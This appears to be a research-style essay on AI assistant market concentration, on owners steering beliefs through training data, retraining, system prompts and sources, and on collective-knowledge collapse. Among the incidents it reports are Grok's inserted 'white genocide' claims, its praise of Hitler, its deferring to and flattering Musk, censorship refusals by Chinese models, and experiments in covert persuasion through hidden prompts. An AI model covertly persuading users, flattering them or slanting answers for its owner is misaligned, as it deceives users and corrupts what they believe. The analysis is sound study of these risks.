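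Other ways of counting give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate for September 2026 that covers web and app sessions on six assistants. On that measure, ChatGPT alone would push the index above 6,500. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts clicks from chatbots to other websites, and gave ChatGPT 76.85 per cent of them in April 2026, down from 84.21 per cent a year earlier. Fortune cited data on phone apps alone, in which ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026. These sources cannot all be measuring the same market, which is why Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) could report that drop as new in June, five months after the app data showed it.

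All of these measures leave out a lot. Momentic's seven assistants do not include Meta AI, which people mostly use inside WhatsApp and Instagram, or Doubao, which is larger in China than any of the seven. They also exclude the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, which reached 1.5 billion people by the time of the 2025 hearing. The report behind the 81 per cent estimate used to compare AI with search engines, but it can no longer do so reliably, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026). An information monopoly would mean one supplier answering most of what people ask anywhere, and nobody has good figures for that.

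### What keeps the market open

The leading models are close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In November 2026, Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on that index with a score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was a lead of roughly four months. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

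Two models that tie on tests can still perform differently in practice. When Epoch's staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude. Yet Claude's website receives about a fifth as many visits as ChatGPT's. That gap is hard to explain by quality alone, so habit, price and a familiar name probably count for a lot.

People do try other assistants, but fewer have left ChatGPT than its falling share suggests. Its monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Momentic's figures. Its share fell mainly because visits to Gemini and Claude grew. Some users did switch. Claude's visits more than doubled between February and March 2026, and Statcounter links a spike that month to "QuitGPT", a wave of people leaving ChatGPT. Claude kept most of the gain and grew again in October.

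Prices are falling too. In October 2026, OpenAI priced its GPT-6.1 Terra model for software developers at $1 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) read and $5 per million written, and Anthropic priced its small Claude Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of that. One would expect competition to make answers cheap, but companies with patient investors can also sell below cost until weaker rivals give up. Perplexity's web visits fell by 60 per cent in the year to October.

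Imitation limits how long anyone can profit from a lead. Developers copy published methods and can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. An expert witness for Google said at the 2025 hearing that newcomers such as DeepSeek and Grok had reached the top ten within months. Google wanted mild remedies, so its witnesses had reason to stress the competition. Perplexity avoided the cost of training a model from scratch by building on open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, although such models trail the best by some months.

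### Chips, models and distribution

By these figures, the market for AI assistants is an oligopoly, with one company well ahead. The three largest assistants received 94 per cent of the visits in Momentic's table in February 2025 and 93 per cent in October 2026. Claude replaced DeepSeek in the top three, so a company outside that group can break in, but there is no sign of the market opening to many suppliers. The market for models is also an oligopoly, but a more even one, because the leaders keep overtaking each other.

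Ownership is most concentrated in the supply of chips, where each of several steps depends largely on one company. That gives Nvidia or TSMC influence over how many people can build an assistant, but not over what the assistant says. In distribution, Google's contracts to be the default search engine covered about half of US searches. They helped it keep the monopolies that Judge Mehta found in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

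Google is also the one company with a strong position at every layer. It designs its own AI chips, trains a leading model, and owns Android, Chrome and an index of the web that other developers would like to use. Part of the fall in the concentration index came from Gemini's growth. That looks like healthy competition for now, but it would look different if Gemini overtook ChatGPT and kept growing. Gemini's share of web visits has slipped every month since June 2026, though those figures leave out most of its use on phones, where defaults matter most.

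## How the owner of a widely used AI can steer beliefs

A company whose AI answers most of a country's questions can steer beliefs only if it can change the answers without driving users away and the new answers change people's minds. A developer has several easy ways to change the answers, but persuading people in everyday use looks a good deal harder than the early experiments suggested.

### Training text

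Developers gather much of their training text from the open web, where many governments publish favourable news for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with these articles. Those documents made up 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese part and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Known government or news sites supplied 12 per cent of the matching documents, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

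The team then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. In nearly 80 per cent of cases, a version trained on 6,400 articles gave Chinese answers about China's politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 articles called it a democracy. Commercial models have a similar slant. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments that tightly control the media more favourably when answering in the national language. That last result is a correlation, and outsiders don't know exactly what text ChatGPT or Claude was trained on.

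Training text therefore gives some influence to governments that own no AI, especially in languages with little other writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the share of state media in Uyghur web data at up to 17.8 per cent. Developers can counter this influence by filtering the text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Russian state propaganda, arguing that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so the web over-represents the official one. Such filtering also steers a model, and the public knows about this case because the developers disclosed it. An outsider can detect a slant by asking a model the same question in two languages, but usually can't tell whether the slant is deliberate.

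### Later training

Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it to favour some answers, and the change leaves no written instruction for anyone to leak.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how two versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, answered questions about abortion in February and July 2026. The older version took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers, both to the first question and to the first message pressing it for a view. The newer version answered conservatives more readily, and the content of its answers also changed. The change matches Musk's public statements, but it could be a side effect of other training decisions. An audit that counted every refusal as a neutral answer would have missed the change, because it disappears from the average when refusals are scored that way. Grok was also the only assistant in the audit whose answers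 about guns shifted to suit the user's stance on abortion. This is closer to flattery than to propaganda, because different users get different answers.

### The system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt is the steering method that takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to use clumsily. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

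That July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, days after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In the same week, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model's reasoning was that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If so, a model can repeat its owner's views without anyone instructing it to. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a later prompt that tells Grok to trust its own knowledge and values "even if search results are about Grok". In November, Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk attributed this to users manipulating it.

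Users caught all of these within days because the answers were absurd and Grok gave many of them in public. An owner who asked only for a slightly warmer tone towards one party in private conversations would be harder to catch. Publishing the prompt helps only if the company uses the one it publishes. Auditors can do better by asking an assistant the same questions every week and looking for sudden changes.

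### Sources and rankings

Many assistants look up web pages before they answer, so the operator also decides which pages they use. The best-known evidence on ranking predates these assistants. In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters researched candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. A later replication, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, summarises the result as a shift of up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* explains that Epstein's group measures the increase in votes for the favoured candidate as a percentage of her initial votes. If her support rises from 50 people out of 100 to 60, that is a shift of 20 per cent, although only 10 people changed their minds.

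*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to single answers, like those an assistant gives. The researchers asked 1,736 Americans to judge two candidates for prime minister of Australia, so that nobody would have a settled view. This makes the effect easy to see but also exaggerates it, because voters in a real election have usually heard of the candidates and can read about them elsewhere.

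An owner can go further and write the sources. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared almost all of its 885,000 articles with Wikipedia's. More than half of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the original. The rest differed more and had worse sources, with 11.7 per cent citing at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, against 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's blacklist partly reflects its editors' own norms, but Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on ratings that combined outside experts' judgements.

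Two studies of how much Grokipedia cites academic sources point in different directions, but they count different things on different sets of articles, so both can be right. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited, compared with two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which includes a check from September 2026 on 200 core topics, reports that academic work makes up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's.

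Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a language classifier to score the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on both sites. Grokipedia's version read as more conservative for nine in ten Republicans but for only about half of Democrats. It made the most liberal politicians' biographies more liberal and the most conservative politicians' biographies more conservative. Republicans whose races Musk's political committee had spent money on got no detectable extra help. The classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions at length, so part of the effect may be harmless.

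Because an encyclopedia is public, researchers could make these comparisons within days of the launch, but they found later changes harder to follow. According to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, the site froze on 24 April 2026 while readers kept submitting corrections, and many accepted edits were relabelled as rejected in its log. Editing had resumed by 1 October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Meanwhile, other companies' assistants had begun citing the site. DiResta and Robertson report a count of 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, so Grokipedia's influence is still small, but it gives xAI some influence over people who have never opened Grok.

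### What a model leaves out

The clearest cases of omission come from China. AI services there must register with the internet regulator before launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for the Western ones. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

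Newer models still refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports these rates for requests in English:

| Model | Requests about China refused (%) | Requests about other countries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 |

Doubao seems to avoid political topics about any country, while the other three mainly avoid those about China. Russian models behave similarly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when users asked in Russian about political figures.

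Some of the censorship is trained into a model's weights, and some is in filters that the company runs around the model. Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware avoids only the filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided sensitive subjects even when people ran it on their own machines, and that models trained on its answers did too. Not all Chinese developers train their models this way. In *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Filters outside the model can be cruder. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused five questions about the finances of the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

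Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when its answer leaves out the awkward part. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tracks a shift from refusals to such omissions in models that describe images. Two older Chinese models refused 9 and 11 per cent of prompts, while the newest refused 0.1 per cent, less than any of the non-Chinese models. But models of every origin failed to convey the expected facts about politically sensitive images at least 77 per cent of the time. An omission by itself is therefore poor evidence of censorship, so an auditor has to compare a model's answers on sensitive subjects with its answers on ordinary ones, or with rival models' answers.

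### How far a conversation moves people

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a language model writing assistant whose suggestions leaned one way. Their posts leaned the same way, according to 500 independent raters, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with such an assistant spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time reacting to its suggestions.

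In later experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical set-up moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. The effect was 8.3 points when the model was told only to be persuasive and 10.6 when it was told to use facts and evidence. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, while the team estimated that ten times more training computation would add only 1.6.

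According to these results, whoever controls later training has an advantage, but that need not be a large company. The team made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least twelve drafts for each reply. Making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the model's claims were inaccurate, against 16 per cent on average.

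Several of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching, so it probably wins by supplying more information. Participants mostly could not tell when it was wrong. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on both what people do and what they say.

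The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From a changed answer to a controlled society

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a subject that researchers chose. Velez and colleagues tested what an owner could achieve in ordinary use. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the normal version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly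 argued against their view.

The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. These shifts are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the smaller one is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The hidden campaign missed many people and had little effect on those it reached. Four in ten never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had picked one that comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and had added news stories and suggested topics to prompt such talk. When the assistant did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect did not clearly grow from week to week. Epstein's group had found that the effects of repeated exposure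 add up, but in simulations where researchers could ensure that everyone saw the biased material.

Users of the altered assistant also rated it as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. The researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so nobody knows how many would otherwise have stopped using it. Noticing bias may not protect people either. In one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, the 8.6 per cent who spotted the bias shifted further than the rest.

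An owner could push harder than the researchers did, who changed only the system prompt and kept their instruction mild to avoid suspicion. A company could also slant the model's sources and train it to persuade. That would probably persuade more people, but it would also leave more evidence for auditors and journalists to find. The known cases are a biased sample, because a company that steered its assistant skilfully would not appear among them.

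Small effects can matter when an assistant has a billion users. Suppose 100 million people vote in a referendum, half of them use the same assistant, and half of those users oppose the side its owner prefers. If the assistant changed the minds of 1 per cent of these 25 million opponents, 250,000 votes would switch, enough to reverse any defeat for the owner's side narrower than 50.25 to 49.75 per cent. Few referendums are that close, but a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidential election of 2000. An owner could also concentrate the effort in the last week, so that the effect had less time to fade before the vote.

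Tipping a close vote does not give an owner control of a society. The losing side still has its newspapers and preferred assistants and can contest the next election. The owner would have to win again on every issue while keeping the effort secret from employees and users. China's government has more control because chatbots add to the power it already had, through law and force, to censor the press, search engines and social media. A user there who distrusts a chatbot's answer has trouble finding a better one.

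In open societies, an owner's best opportunity is probably on subjects where people have no settled opinion and consult no other source, such as a local candidate or an obscure ballot measure. The Americans in Epstein's study who chose an Australian prime minister were in a similar position. Requests for voting advice are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and only 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

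## What happens to shared knowledge when everyone consults one AI

An AI that everyone consults could damage shared knowledge even if its owner never tries to steer anyone. The AI learns from what people write, and some of what they write comes from the AI, so its mistakes can end up in its own training data. People may also stop working things out for themselves and posting the results where others can find them. Economists have modeled both dangers, and researchers have begun to measure how AI changes what people write and share.

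### An AI that learns from its own audience

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person begins with an estimate of an unknown number, such as how many people in a town have flu, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, they normally end up agreeing. The number they agree on depends on who listens to whom, because a person with a large audience has more influence.

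The economists then add an aggregator, a source that combines many people's beliefs into one answer and feeds it back to them. Here the aggregator is an AI, and its answer *a* changes over time as follows:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) *m*(*t*)

In this equation, *m* is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and the weights show how much each person counts in the training data. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the AI changes. When it is close to 1, the AI mostly repeats its previous answer, and when it is close to 0, the AI follows current opinion. People combine the AI's answer with what they hear from one another:

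*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ* *a*(*t*)

Here *pᵢ* is person *i*'s belief, *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*, and *βᵢ* is how much person *i* relies on the AI.

People's first estimates are all equally good evidence, so the best possible answer is the plain average of those estimates. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief people finally settle on.

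Suppose, using invented figures, that three people start with estimates of 10, 10 and 40, and each gives all three estimates equal weight. Without an AI, they all move to 20 and stay there, so the learning gap is zero. Now suppose they also consult an AI that trains only on the first two people, with *ρ* = 0.5 and everyone's reliance *β* = 0.5. In the first step, the people talk to one another and reach 20, while the AI takes its first answer, 10, from the two people it trains on. In the second step, each person and the AI average 20 with 10 and reach 15. They all stay there, so the learning gap is 5. The third person's influence on the outcome has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6, although the other two still treat that person as an equal.

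This example shows the effect of training weights, not the paper's result about fast retraining. Slower retraining would make things worse here, because the AI would keep its lopsided first answer for longer. With *ρ* = 0.9, everyone would settle at about 11.7. If the AI gave all three people equal weight, they would end up at 20 at any retraining speed.

The result about speed concerns a developer who doesn't know exactly how people are connected or how much they rely on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues divide society into a majority and a minority that each talk mostly among themselves. Even without an AI, this separation gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is 67 per cent of the population, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to an outsider, the majority has 78 per cent of the influence. An AI could correct this by giving the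 minority extra weight, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are.

The paper proves that some range of training weights improves learning across all the levels of separation and reliance considered if the AI's updating speed, *ρ*, is below a threshold, but that no range does if it is above. A fast AI trains on current opinion, which already contains the majority's excess influence and the AI's own earlier answers, and then feeds both back to the public.

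An AI that is retrained quickly could still help a particular society if its weights happened to suit that society. The proof also covers a very wide range of societies. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must start above a fourfold preference for one's own group and extend beyond a fortyfold one, although the economists say these bounds are sufficient and may not be necessary. Nobody has measured *ρ* for a real AI, so it is unclear which side of the threshold today's assistants fall on.

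Training that favours the majority does harm more reliably. In the same two-to-one society, an AI that gives the majority more than 80 per cent of the training weight always widens the learning gap, and the gap widens more when the groups are more separated. Favouring the minority can help when the groups are moderately separated. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very divided one the groups talk to each other too little to keep the AI's answer in check.

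The model's comparison of one AI with several is most relevant to the idea of a brain for the world. This version of the model has two topics and two groups, each with first-hand knowledge of only one topic. For example, one town might know about hospitals and the other about factories. Each local aggregator, such as a town newspaper or a specialised AI, covers one topic and trains only on the group that knows it. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve learning about both topics compared with having no aggregator, but replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so if it trains mainly on the hospital town, its information about factories will be poor.

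Much depends on that assumption, because a single company's AI that learned to trust nurses about wards and engineers about machinery would behave like several local aggregators. The theorem also assumes that people who know nothing about a topic start out believing the number is zero, so giving them any weight lowers the answer. In reality, they might have no opinion. The theorem is a good argument against giving the same people the same weight on every subject, but not against having a single owner or data centre.

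### How good advice can weaken common knowledge

In that model, people get all their evidence at the start and can only combine it well or badly. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether people would keep gathering evidence at all.

They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, from knowledge of one's own case. A doctor needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient, and in the model, knowledge of the patient is worthless without knowledge of the disease. Effort produces both kinds at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and also learns something that could help others. The programmer is rewarded by the repair but gains almost nothing from the help to others.

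If an AI agent gives each person accurate advice about their own case, everyone benefits at first and sensibly puts less effort into studying it themselves. But that effort also produces general knowledge as a by-product, and general knowledge needs constant renewal because new diseases appear and software changes. As general knowledge declines, people gain less from studying their own cases, so they cut their effort again. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears and nobody knows enough to use the AI's advice, even though it is as accurate as before.

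Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 per cent. When the stock of general knowledge is small, the effort needed to maintain it is roughly proportional to the square of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the necessary effort to about a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, halving the stock only halves the effort people make, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

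If the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice reduces general knowledge without making it collapse. If it is above 4, general knowledge collapses once the AI passes a certain accuracy, no matter how much there was at the start. Below that accuracy, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps a good stock of it, and one that starts with too little loses it all.

People's long-run welfare can therefore rise with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then fall. The economists consider a policy of suspending the advice until general knowledge recovers and then capping its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reply in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer has any incentive to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a cap or check that others complied.

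Pooling human knowledge more widely is a more attractive remedy. If what people learn reaches a million others instead of a thousand, the same effort adds more to general knowledge, which makes further effort more worthwhile. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and lets society tolerate more accurate AI without a collapse. But the returns diminish. For large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the tolerable accuracy by about the same amount.

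The result that one worldwide community is best doesn't contradict the case for local aggregators, because here people are pooling new findings about something that is the same everywhere, and no AI is feeding their own opinions back to them. Wells's encyclopaedia could fit both models if it relied on the right specialists for each subject.

### Would people really stop learning?

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the essayist Hollis Robbins objects that the people in the collapse model are identical, live for one period, and learn only for their own benefit. Real societies include older experts who teach and correct others, and AI doesn't remove their reasons for doing so. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who use decades of experience to help children survive. Even a few such experts would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

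One extension of the model supports Robbins on that point, because a steady supply of knowledge that doesn't depend on people's effort keeps the stock of knowledge from falling to zero. But the stock can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still reduces it. Today's experts were once beginners, and nobody will replace them unless younger people keep learning.

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and the threat of lawsuits to keep them studying. An elasticity of 4 also seems high. Most estimates of how much individual workers change their hours in response to pay are below 1, though learning may be easier to skip than work. If a 1 per cent cut in effort reduces the public by-product by only half a per cent, collapse requires an even higher elasticity, above 8.

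Their other main objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results any biologist can use. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also allow for this, especially where a computer can check the results, as with mathematical proofs. They find that AI's discoveries keep the stock of general knowledge from falling to zero, but that better personal advice still reduces it. Their calculation keeps the rate of discovery fixed while the advice improves, but in practice the same progress in AI may improve both. If discoveries increased fast enough, general knowledge could grow even as people made less effort.

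The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the centre that published the model, partly answers these objections. It states that in professions with mandatory training, AI "erodes but doesn't eliminate collective knowledge", and that AI's own discoveries make a collapse less likely. This suggests that the fields most at risk are those where training isn't mandatory and AI discovers little.

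Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI right afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead. The gains faded among the few students who had mainly asked AI to write for them. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on a later test.

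The students' results count against the idea that AI must make people learn less. But the students all had the same limited time and earned more if they did well. The collapse model is about people who can stop studying whenever they like, and this experiment was not designed to show how many would.

### How similar AI answers are

In the model of an AI that learns from its audience, people end up agreeing with or without the AI, so the model can't show whether AI reduces the variety in what people think. Researchers have studied this question by comparing texts. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then scores how closely two lists match, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

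*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

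*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which average between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also cautions that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

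The best-known example from the original study is more extreme and less typical than it first appeared. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers shared by the original team and found rivers in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent, so there was one dominant idea, followed by many rare ones. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

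A fair test needs human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. An earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), compared models with people on standard creativity tests. Answers from different models resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. The study tested models that are now about two years old, but its finding is the best evidence here that switching to a competitor's assistant may bring little extra variety.

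The wording of a request makes some difference. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. A company could add such an instruction to its system prompt so that users would not have to. The researchers did not test whether the results were better to read.

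### Better individual work, less variety overall

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises experiments suggesting that people's work can become more alike even when they use AI only as a starting point. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, readers judged stories more creative when the writers had received plot ideas from AI, but those stories were more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found a similar narrowing when people used ChatGPT to come up with ideas. The paper also describes a comparison by Moon and colleagues, in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. The GPT-4 essays were written by AI alone, so this result doesn't show what happens when a person edits the draft.

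*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six experiments from four studies and estimates that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. With so few experiments, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.33. The effect also varies with the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case, a toy design task in which only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the human ones. The same review describes a study of 52,000 chess players, who improved with feedback from chess software but converged on similar opening moves.

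This narrowing is hard to stop because each person has a good reason to accept the help. A writer whose story improves doesn't notice that the AI has improved a thousand other stories in the same way. Even if they did notice, giving up the AI would make their own story worse and hardly affect the overall variety. Readers lose that variety, and so does any group that needs a wide range of ideas to solve its problems.

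How people receive AI help may matter more than whether they receive it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with plots from ten different AI characters, and the writers' stories remained as varied as those written without AI. In the student experiment by Contractor and Reyes, essays written with access to AI were no more alike than the others, but those students mostly asked AI for explanations, and they were writing about facts, where even unaided essays are likely to overlap. Much of the loss of variety in the earlier experiments may therefore come from giving everyone suggestions from the same model in the same way. A single popular assistant with one system prompt also does this, though users who bring their own questions and drafts will get more varied answers than people in an experiment.

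### Fewer contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, closely resembles the pool of general knowledge in the collapse model. Its answers have helped to train language models. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to comparable sites that ChatGPT had affected less. Activity has continued to fall since.

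Easy questions have declined the most. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT's release, about 33 per cent were basic and 15 per cent were advanced. Three years later, fewer than 7 per cent were basic and 54 per cent were advanced. The drop in easier questions occurred almost entirely in subjects where the site already had plenty of material, which language models should know best. This fits the idea that people stop asking questions in public once AI can answer them well.

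These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so they do not show that programmers are asking a greater number of advanced questions. If the total fell by more than about 72 per cent, that number fell too. Losing the basic questions may do little harm in itself, since many already had answers on the site.

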